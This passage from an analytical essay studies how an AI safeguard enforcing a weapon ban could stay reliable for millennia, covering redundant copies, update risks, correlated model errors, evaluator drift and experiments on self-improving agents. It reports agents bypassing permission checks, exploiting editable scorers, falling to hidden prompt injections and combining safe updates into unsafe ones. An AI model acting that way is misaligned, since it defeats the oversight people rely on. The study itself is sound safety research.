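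Finnveden and colleagues propose a remedy similar to MacAskill's plan to reload the original AI. The founders would also teach that AI how to treat many borderline cases, so that the institution could ask it about new situations. But the original AI knows nothing about the present, so systems that have changed since it was stored must brief it. To limit the influence of any one briefing, Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking several copies, briefing each differently and letting them discuss the answer. If all the current systems share a misconception, though, every briefing may contain it.

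### Computing with unreliable parts

Error correction can protect a calculation as well as a file. John von Neumann proposed a design for reliable logic circuits in 1953 (Gacs and Reif, 1988). In a simple scheme of this kind, several pieces of hardware each perform the same step, and the most common answer becomes the input to the next step. According to Finnveden and colleagues, the hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

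Gács's *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* studies rows of simple identical machines called cells. Each cell repeatedly updates its state based on its neighbours, and sometimes makes an error. A block of cells can act as one larger, more reliable cell, a block of those larger cells can act as an even more reliable one, and so on. If the chance of damage at one level is ε, it is roughly ε² at the next, so 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in a million and then 1 in a trillion.

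An infinite row built this way can store information forever, but a finite one always loses it eventually, because there is a tiny chance that enough cells go wrong together to erase it. In some designs, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of cells, so a machine of practical size could easily keep the information for more than 10,000 years.

These results assume that an error changes only a cell's current state, never the rule by which it updates. An update to a safeguard does change the rule. If the new rule is wrong, error correction will keep the cells following it.

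### How many copies would last for ever?

If the number of copies is fixed, all of them will eventually be lost, but even slow growth in their number can prevent this. Sandberg and Armstrong prove this in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012) for copies that fail independently. Suppose each copy has a probability μ of being destroyed in any year, and the survivors replace lost copies before the next year begins. The chance of losing all N copies in one year is then μ^N. If N is fixed, that chance is the same every year, so the probability that any copy survives tends to zero over time.

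Now let the number of copies in year t be the logarithm of t to some base a, where a is greater than 1 but less than 1/μ. The chance of losing them all in year t is

μ^(logₐ t) = t^(logₐ μ) = 1/t^b

where b = ln(1/μ)/ln a. Because a is less than 1/μ, b is greater than 1, and the sum of 1/t^b over all years is then finite. By the finite-sum condition, the copies have some chance of lasting for ever, provided there is at least one to begin with. Rounding the number of copies down to a whole number makes each term at most 1/μ times larger, so the sum is still finite.

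With μ at 1% and a at 10, this becomes an easy rule, which is to keep as many copies as the year has digits. The safeguard has one copy until year 9, two from year 10, three from year 100 and five in year 10,000. The yearly chances add up to

9 × 0.01 + 90 × 0.0001 + 900 × 0.000001 + … = 0.09 + 0.009 + 0.0009 + … = 0.1

so the total risk never exceeds 10%. Keeping two more copies than that at every stage lowers the limit to 0.001%. But growth can be too slow. If the operators added a copy only each time the safeguard's age grew a hundredfold, the sum would be infinite.

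Sandberg and Armstrong admit that independence is very hard to achieve. They expect the main danger to become events that destroy every copy, such as a fault in the system that replaces lost copies, because the chance of many separate accidents coinciding soon becomes minuscule. They suggest running several replacement systems and increasing their number with the logarithm of time as well, but this does not protect against outside events that affect all the copies at once.

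### The limit set by common causes

In a *common-cause failure*, one event defeats several copies or checks at once. Suppose a safeguard has three copies, each with a 1% chance of loss per year. If the losses are independent, all three copies are lost in the same year about once in a million years. But if 1% of losses come from events that strike every copy, such an event happens about once in 10,000 years. These events alone give the safeguard a 63% chance of final failure over 10,000 years.

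| Share of losses that strike every copy | Failure within 10,000 years, three copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 64% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Seven extra copies greatly reduce the risk if no loss strikes every copy at once, but barely reduce it if 1 loss in 100 does. Keeping the 10,000-year risk to 0.5% would require that no more than about 1 loss in 20,000 strike every copy, regardless of the number of copies. For the risk to stay bounded forever, the yearly chance of such a loss would have to meet the finite-sum condition.

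An update sent to every copy at once is a common cause of failure that the operators create themselves. In the running example, q is 1 in a million whether the safeguard has three copies or 3,000, as long as they all install the same update on the same day. Doubling an airline's spare computers would not have helped when CrowdStrike's faulty update arrived if all its computers ran the same software.

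### Staggered updates

Operators can install each update on one copy and wait before installing it on the rest. If the new version fails during the wait, the other copies are still running the old one. However, waiting leaves most of the safeguard out of date for longer.

The decay model can show how long to wait. Suppose people watching the first copy detect a flaw at a rate of d per year, so that a flaw is still hidden after w years with probability e^(−dw). Suppose also that decay comes from changing threats, so an update that arrives w years late is already w years old. With updates every T years, the average failure rate is then

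(q/T) × e^(−dw) + a(T/2 + w)

Waiting shrinks the first term and increases the second. The best wait is ln(qd/(aT))/d years, or zero if that is negative. The table uses the earlier values, with T at two years and *a* at 5 × 10⁻⁷, and assumes a flaw takes one year on average to detect.

| Wait before updating the other copies | Failure within 10,000 years, no verification (q = 1 in 1,000) | With verification (q = 1 in a million) |
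|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 1.0% |
| 1 year | 84% | 1.2% |
| 2 years | 50% | 1.6% |
| 7 years | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| 20 years | 10% | 10% |

Without verification, waiting about seven years is best and cuts the risk enormously. Since new updates arrive every two years, the operators would need several trial copies, each testing a different version. With verification, waiting does more harm than good, because few flaws remain to be caught and the old version grows more dangerous every year. The model may overestimate that harm, since the first copy already has the new protection and might compensate for the others.

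Waiting a day or two is worthwhile in either case. It would reveal any flaw that crashes machines within minutes, as CrowdStrike's did, and in this model a day's delay adds only about 0.001 percentage points to the 10,000-year risk. But operators might have to skip the wait if somebody had just discovered an easier way to build the weapon.

Staggering updates does little to catch flaws with rare triggers. If a flaw takes a century on average to show up, it has a 93% chance of still being hidden after seven years. Some flaws do no harm until every copy has them. For instance, if the copies check one another's inspection reports, those still running the old version will notice what the new one overlooks, but that protection ends when the last copy is updated. Weapon-makers who find a flaw in the first copy also have a strong reason to keep quiet until the others have it too.

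### Copies of different design

Another defence is to give the copies different programs, written separately to do the same job, and let them vote. Engineers call this *N-version programming*. No single update then reaches every copy, but the method's value depends on whether separately written programs have different flaws.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1984 test of this. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255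 tests, when independent failures would have produced about 126, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged.

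In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They generated 69 programs from combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the first 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake, which programs in all three languages made, was to use the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

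Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 of the million tests on average, and a vote among three failed 131, about a third as many. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed less than once, an improvement of several hundredfold. If voting also made a safeguard three times as reliable, its 10,000-year risk from updates would fall from 0.5% to 0.17%. Making verification three times as good would reduce the risk by the same amount.

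The source of the variety matters. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs from the same model gave 27% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, compared with 44% for programs from different models. Changing the wording of the instructions made hardly any difference. Failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed, which is discouraging for a safeguard whose worst flaws are likely to have unusual triggers.

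Comparing different designs can also reveal flaws without a vote. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. The weapon ban has no equivalent of a red signal, since stopping inspections is itself dangerous, but operators would still know to look for a flaw when the designs disagreed. They would get no warning of a flaw common to all the designs, such as a material missing from their shared specification.

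### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Finnveden and colleagues suggest protecting an institution's goals with a vote among many AI systems that have slightly different backgrounds. The vote would cancel out drift that is effectively random, but not drift that the systems share.

Today's models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which from the vote.

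Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of independent votes. If n voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large n becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were related. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. With independent errors, unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong.

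The problem may be worse among the strongest models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent votes. The correlation barely changed when the researchers adjusted for how hard weaker models found each question, which suggests that shared difficulty explains little of it. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

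Adding weaker models to a panel can make its errors more independent but its votes less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of strong and weak models. Adding five weak models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three strong models alone.

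Founders could also measure how different the candidates are before choosing among them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how much better texts from 38 models compress together than apart, a sign of shared patterns. The most dissimilar pairs had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs. That reduction is useful, but it still leaves spare copies far short of their theoretical value.

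The three AIs in a safeguard would also have to stay different. If they train on each other's reports, or copy whichever method works best, they will gradually come to share flaws. Keeping them different means maintaining three designs for 10,000 years and writing and verifying three sets of updates.

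## When the AI judges its own updates

The running example assumes that verification has a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 at every update for 10,000 years. That assumption is hard to justify if the same AI proposes and approves the updates, because an update can then change the approver. A flaw in the AI's judgement raises the miss rate for every later update, which also raises q, the chance of failure per update.

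### How a weaker judge raises the risk

Suppose 1 in 1,000 proposed updates would ruin the AI's judgement, so that it approved everything from then on. While its judgement is sound, the AI misses only 1 in 1,000 of these updates, so the chance that one gets through in 10,000 years is 0.5%. After that, q is 1 in 1,000 and final failure usually follows. The total risk of final failure rises from 0.5% to about 0.9%.

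A gradual decline does far more damage. If every update makes the AI 0.1% more likely to miss a flaw, the miss rate climbs from 1 in 1,000 to about 15% by the 5,000th update. The cumulative failure probability is then 14%, and after about 6,900 updates the AI would miss every flaw. A good judge can catch an update that would ruin it in one step, but it is unlikely to notice such a small decline, and each new version is a slightly worse judge than the last.

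Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, call a change in the criteria for judging updates *evaluator drift*. They point out that an evaluator can also do harm without drifting, if it is biased from the start. For example, a coding agent might bypass a permission check to finish a task. An evaluator that rewards finished tasks and ignores permissions will give this a high score. The agent may then save the method as a reusable skill, and a model trained on the agent's work may learn it. If engineers then revise the evaluator using work that it approved earlier, its bias may grow.

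### How drift adds up

In a simple model without correction, each update shifts the AI's standards by a random step, typically one unit, along a single scale, such as how readily inspectors treat an unfamiliar building as a possible workshop. Steps in opposite directions only partly cancel. The variance (the average squared deviation from the original standard) grows by 1 with each update, so the typical deviation after n updates is √n, or about 71 units after 5,000 updates.

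If each update also removes a tenth of the existing deviation, the variance V becomes 0.81V + 1 at each update and stops changing when V = 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The typical deviation therefore settles near 2.3 within about 20 updates. Correction also limits a steady push in one direction. A push of 0.1 units per update would add up to 500 units over 5,000 updates without correction, but only 1 unit with it.

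This works only if the AI measures its deviation from something that does not drift.

| What the correction aims at | Typical deviation after 5,000 updates | After 500,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no correction) | 71 | 707 |
| The previous version | 64 | 636 |
| A reference that drifts by 0.1 units per update | 7.4 | 71 |
| The fixed original | 2.3 | 2.3 |

An AI that compares itself with its predecessor can undo a tenth of the latest change but none of the earlier ones, so it drifts almost as far as an AI with no correction. Comparing the AI with a slowly drifting reference works much better for 10,000 years, but over a million years the AI still drifts as far from the original as it would in 10,000 years without correction.

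Even with a fixed reference, several steps in the same direction will occasionally produce a large deviation. If the steps follow a bell curve and a deviation of 10 units would end the protection, the chance of reaching it is about 4% in 10,000 years and 98% in a million. Correcting a fifth of the deviation at each update, instead of a tenth, cuts the million-year risk to about 0.1%. But the chance per update is still constant and above zero, so the total risk keeps rising toward 100%. Correction also comes too late if a single update moves the standards by 10 units.

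### Would a well-disposed AI repair its own drift?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the best-known argument that an AI judging its own updates would reduce its errors over time. In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he says that most agents would want successors that share their own preferences, so if an AI inherits a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion is likely to persist or get worse. But a *corrigible* AI, which accepts correction and helps with it, wants successors that share the overseer's preferences, and it knows that the overseer would prefer a better approximation to a worse one. He concludes that a corrigible AI that starts close enough to those preferences should build successors that are closer still.

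Christiano compares such a series of AIs to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path. He says the comparison holds only if no step lands in a completely different part of the landscape. In the drift model, the single update that moves the standards by 10 units is such a step.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues against relying on this process. Engineers improve a system by finding a problem, understanding it and fixing it. That works well until they have fixed every problem they can detect, after which the process can't improve the system further. The post imagines a shipbuilder who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will reveal leaks and poor handling but not how a storm strains a worn hull, so the builder has to work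 that out from theory.

According to the post, an AI that wants to help is mostly in the same position as the engineers, because it too can only guess how it will behave after it has learned much more and redesigned parts of itself. Training can also hide a problem. If engineers add examples of a bad behaviour and train the AI to avoid it, the behaviour disappears, but they can't tell whether its cause remains. The post says that catching each problem improves the odds, but that the benefit will probably level off quickly, leaving the main problems unsolved.

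Both arguments can be right about different flaws, so much depends on how many kinds of drift the AI can perceive. Suppose that its standards can drift in ten independent directions, with the same total movement per update as before. If it corrects nine of them well but cannot perceive the tenth, its typical deviation after 5,000 updates is about 22. That is less than a third of the uncorrected figure but almost ten times the fully corrected one, and nearly all of it is in the direction the AI cannot perceive. There is reason for some optimism because a safeguard would have centuries to discover such blind spots, but it would have to search for them using methods without the same blind spots.

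Better judgement may not be enough if the judge lacks information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI judge reported defects and a system tried to repair them. When the judge could not see the material that the system had to respect, its false reports led to repairs that added new defects. The repairs left the system worse than at the start on two of three test sets and made no clear difference on the third. A more capable judge did not make up for the missing information.

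*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) goes further and argues that a society of AIs cannot keep improving itself, stay completely isolated and preserve its safety all at once, because isolation creates statistical blind spots. In the drift model, a system with no outside reference also drifts. But the model gives no reason to think the loss of safety must be irreversible once the system can compare itself with something outside, and a system that enforces a weapon ban by inspecting real laboratories is not completely isolated.

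### What experiments have found

Many studies show an AI picking up an unsafe tendency, but Gong and colleagues caution that this does not establish drift over successive updates. To show drift, researchers would have to test the intermediate versions as well as the last one. Gong and colleagues also consider it an open question whether protections that hold at one point survive a long series of varied updates. Several experiments from 2026 test shorter series.

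Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026, *SAHOO*) had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, improve its work on 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles each. They measured drift with an index that combines changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical patterns. The index rose at first and levelled off by the third to fifth cycle, as it would if drift were being corrected. It averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 for the three kinds of task, below the limit of 0.44. However, the procedure stopped work on any task whose index passed the limit, which helps to keep the averages low. The index also trended upwards on 68 of the tasks.

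The results also depended on how easy the rules were to check. Scores rose by 18.3% on programming and 16.8% on mathematics, with no violations of the researchers' rules. On questions that tested truthfulness, scores rose by only 3.8%, and there were 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications. The paper reports both that 91.5% of tasks converged and that 72.5% did not, so it is unclear how often the process converged. Each task had its own short series of cycles, so the experiment could not show what happens when one system carries its changes forward thousands of times.

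Other experiments let an AI rewrite the protections around an agent, which makes them small-scale versions of a self-updating safeguard. Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, used GPT-5.5 to revise another model's instructions, safety rules, records of past failures and tool limits. In one case, a user asked for the best note-taking app, and the agent tried to install one on the user's phone. GPT-5.5 added a rule that let the agent recommend apps but left installation to the user.

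The procedure accepted a revision only if it made the agent safer without making it less useful. Only five of 20 rounds produced such a revision, and the last came after 11 rounds of rejections. Some of the rejected revisions would have made the agent less safe or less useful. The share of all attacks that succeeded fell from 8.6% to 5.5%. But attacks that plant false context succeeded 6.0% of the time against the final version, and 5.0% of the time when the original instructions were put back into it. That difference may be due to chance, but a better average can hide weaker protection against one kind of attack.

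A long series of updates lost much more of its early gains in *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Agents had to resist malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages. These attacks succeeded 50.4% of the time at the start, and an AI then made 128 attempts to improve the defences. When each new version built on the one before, the attack success rate fell to 28.0% at best but was back up to 44.1% by the end, so later updates had undone almost three-quarters of the gain. A search that could return to any earlier version that was still useful enough lowered the attack success rate to 9.3%.

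Wang and colleagues also had an AI devise new attacks against defences that had held up well. Of 82 attacks that fooled one version without disrupting the user's task, 43 also worked against all four other versions tested. Several versions can evidently share a weakness that the original tests do not reveal.

Even an update meant partly to improve safety can make a model less safe. In *SafeEvolve*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with rewards for completing tasks and avoiding harm. Its susceptibility to hidden instructions fell slightly, but its score for complying with harmful requests rose from 56.45 to 63.82. Training the model together with an evolving set of written safety skills cut that score to 12.27, but performance on harmless tasks in the same benchmark fell from 83.09 to 71.31. A new set of skills had to pass a check for losses of safety and usefulness, and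 the system kept the information needed to undo the change.

The skill of the AI that writes the updates matters too. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), each of four models solved tasks, read the records of its own successes and failures, and then rewrote the program that ran it. The only check on a new version was whether it worked as software. After five rounds, two models had gained about 5 points on new tasks and a third had gained about 2, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower than with the 49-line program it had started from. Luna's result shows that a model can study its own mistakes, be free to correct them, and still end up performing worse. The tests measured ability, so they do not show whether the models would have preserved a safety rule.

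### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

A judge can be right about every update and still approve a dangerous system, because two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. One update adds Bob to the group of people who may use the company's bank accounts. Another adds a new account to those the group may use. Bob can now use the new account, which nobody intended and neither update would have allowed by itself.

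To find out how often this happens, they used existing self-improvement methods to generate updates to an AI agent's memory, instructions, skills and tools. Nobody designed the updates to cause trouble. For each pair of updates, they tested the agent with neither, with each one alone and with both. They kept only the pairs where the agent was safe with neither update and with each one alone, and where each update left it as useful as before.

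| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14%) | 15 of 138 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18%) | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

A triple counts as unsafe only if each update in it passed alone and every pair passed together, so checking pairs would have missed all 18 unsafe triples. The rates vary too much between benchmarks to estimate one for a safeguard, and few of these failures would resemble a final failure.

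The number of possible combinations of updates is a problem even if dangerous ones are extremely rare. A series of 5,000 updates contains about 12.5 million pairs and 21 billion triples. If one pair in a billion were fatal, the 5,000th update would be about six times as dangerous as the first, because it could interact with 4,999 earlier ones. The 10,000-year risk would rise from 0.5% to 1.7%, and failure within a million years would be almost certain. If maintainers removed old changes as they added new ones, the number of possible interactions would level off, and so would q, the risk per update.

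Testing the whole system after each update only helps with combinations that the tests happen to activate. Zhang and colleagues keep a map of which changes might interact, and check a combination when the agent is about to act on it. This reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27% on each benchmark and required checks on only 20% to 34% of the candidate actions. Such a monitor would suit the weapon ban, where most decisions involve few of the thousands of past changes. But the map relies on an AI to recognise which interactions matter, and that AI's blind spots could also drift.

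A series of improvements can also damage an AI's ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider an agent that keeps making its model of the world more complex because each addition fits the data better. Without a limit on complexity, the agent can eventually fit almost any pattern, including accidental ones, and its success on past data no longer shows that it will do well on new data. They propose accepting a change only if it clearly improves results on separate data and keeps complexity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. Their guarantee that this works assumes that the data always come from the same source, which would not be true of a safeguard whose opponents keep changing their methods.

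### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The common remedy for evaluator drift is to keep the AI from changing its evaluator. In *Evolution Under Fire*, the AI could rewrite any part of the agent's defences, but the tests, the scoring and the record of results stayed outside its control. The new defences ran in a sealed environment without network access. The guarantee in the Statistical Gödel Machines experiment also depended on separating the AI from its evaluator.

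A protected evaluator gives the AI a reference that does not change, but any errors in the evaluator do not change either. Moser and colleagues constructed a series in which the measured score rises as the true score falls, and the evaluator's only fault is that it stops each test after a set time. Repeating the tests with a longer time limit would reveal the decline, so operators could reserve a more thorough examination for occasional use. It is an open question how fast the true score could fall between examinations if the AI adapted to their timing.

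The evaluator should also be separate from the AI that writes the updates. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a system will learn to satisfy its judge's biases if the same judge both guides the updates and reports the final result. It recommends using a separate judge or different criteria for the report. In the main SHE experiment, GPT-5.5 both wrote the revisions and judged the agent's behaviour, which could have inflated the results. But a second benchmark, judged by GPT-4o, supports the finding, with a harm score of 9.8% for the final version and 19.8% for the original.

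### When the evaluator itself needs updating

An evaluator, like the specification behind a proof, has to change as the threats change. AI developers already find fixed evaluators too limiting, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that they have begun to improve evaluators with the same self-improvement loops the evaluators supervise.

Most of the proposed methods are designed to keep some outside source of truth. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the model it judges, but does not use the judge's own scores to determine which answers count as better when training the judge, since that could reinforce its biases. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) promotes a new evaluator only if it passes a test against an external standard.

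The clearest demonstration is in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026). An AI had to fit circles into a square without overlaps, and it could edit the program that scored its solutions. A second evaluator, which it could not edit, gave the true score from time to time. The editable program did not check whether circles overlapped or stuck out of the square, and it soon gave 35.5 to a solution whose true score was zero. The gap between the two scores exposed the error, and the AI added the missing checks.

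Later, the AI found solutions that exploited a second error, a tolerance for overlaps that was 10,000 times too loose. The scores disagreed again, and the AI repaired this error too. It then matched the best result of an earlier system, AlphaEvolve. A repair to the evaluator counted only if it resolved more of the known disagreements without spoiling cases that were already right. Luo and colleagues stress that agreement on all the cases seen so far does not guarantee that the evaluator will be right in future. Here, the second error came to light only after the first had been repaired.

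The weapon ban has no second evaluator that always knows the answer, so nobody can look up how many secret workshops the inspectors have missed. Its operators could build a few harmless imitation workshops and count how many the inspectors find. They could also rescore old versions of the safeguard with both the old evaluator and its replacement, and investigate every disagreement. Reloading the original AI, as MacAskill suggests, would give them another reference. All three checks help detect drift in judgements about familiar threats, but none can show that the new evaluator is right about a threat its designers have not imagined.

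It may therefore be best to change the evaluator much less often than the rest of the safeguard. If each revision makes the evaluator 5% more likely to miss a dangerous flaw, the running example's 10,000-year risk is 12% with one revision a century and 0.6% with one every thousand years. These figures leave out the growing danger of an outdated evaluator, which could easily be larger over a thousand years.

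The founders could reduce this conflict by separating the parts of the evaluator that go out of date quickly from the rest. Lists of materials and formats for customs records would need frequent revision, while the requirement that nobody build the weapon might never need any. Maintainers could then update the lists, and a core that rarely changed would check their updates. But the core would still have to recognise a wrong entry in a list, even for a material discovered long after the core was designed.
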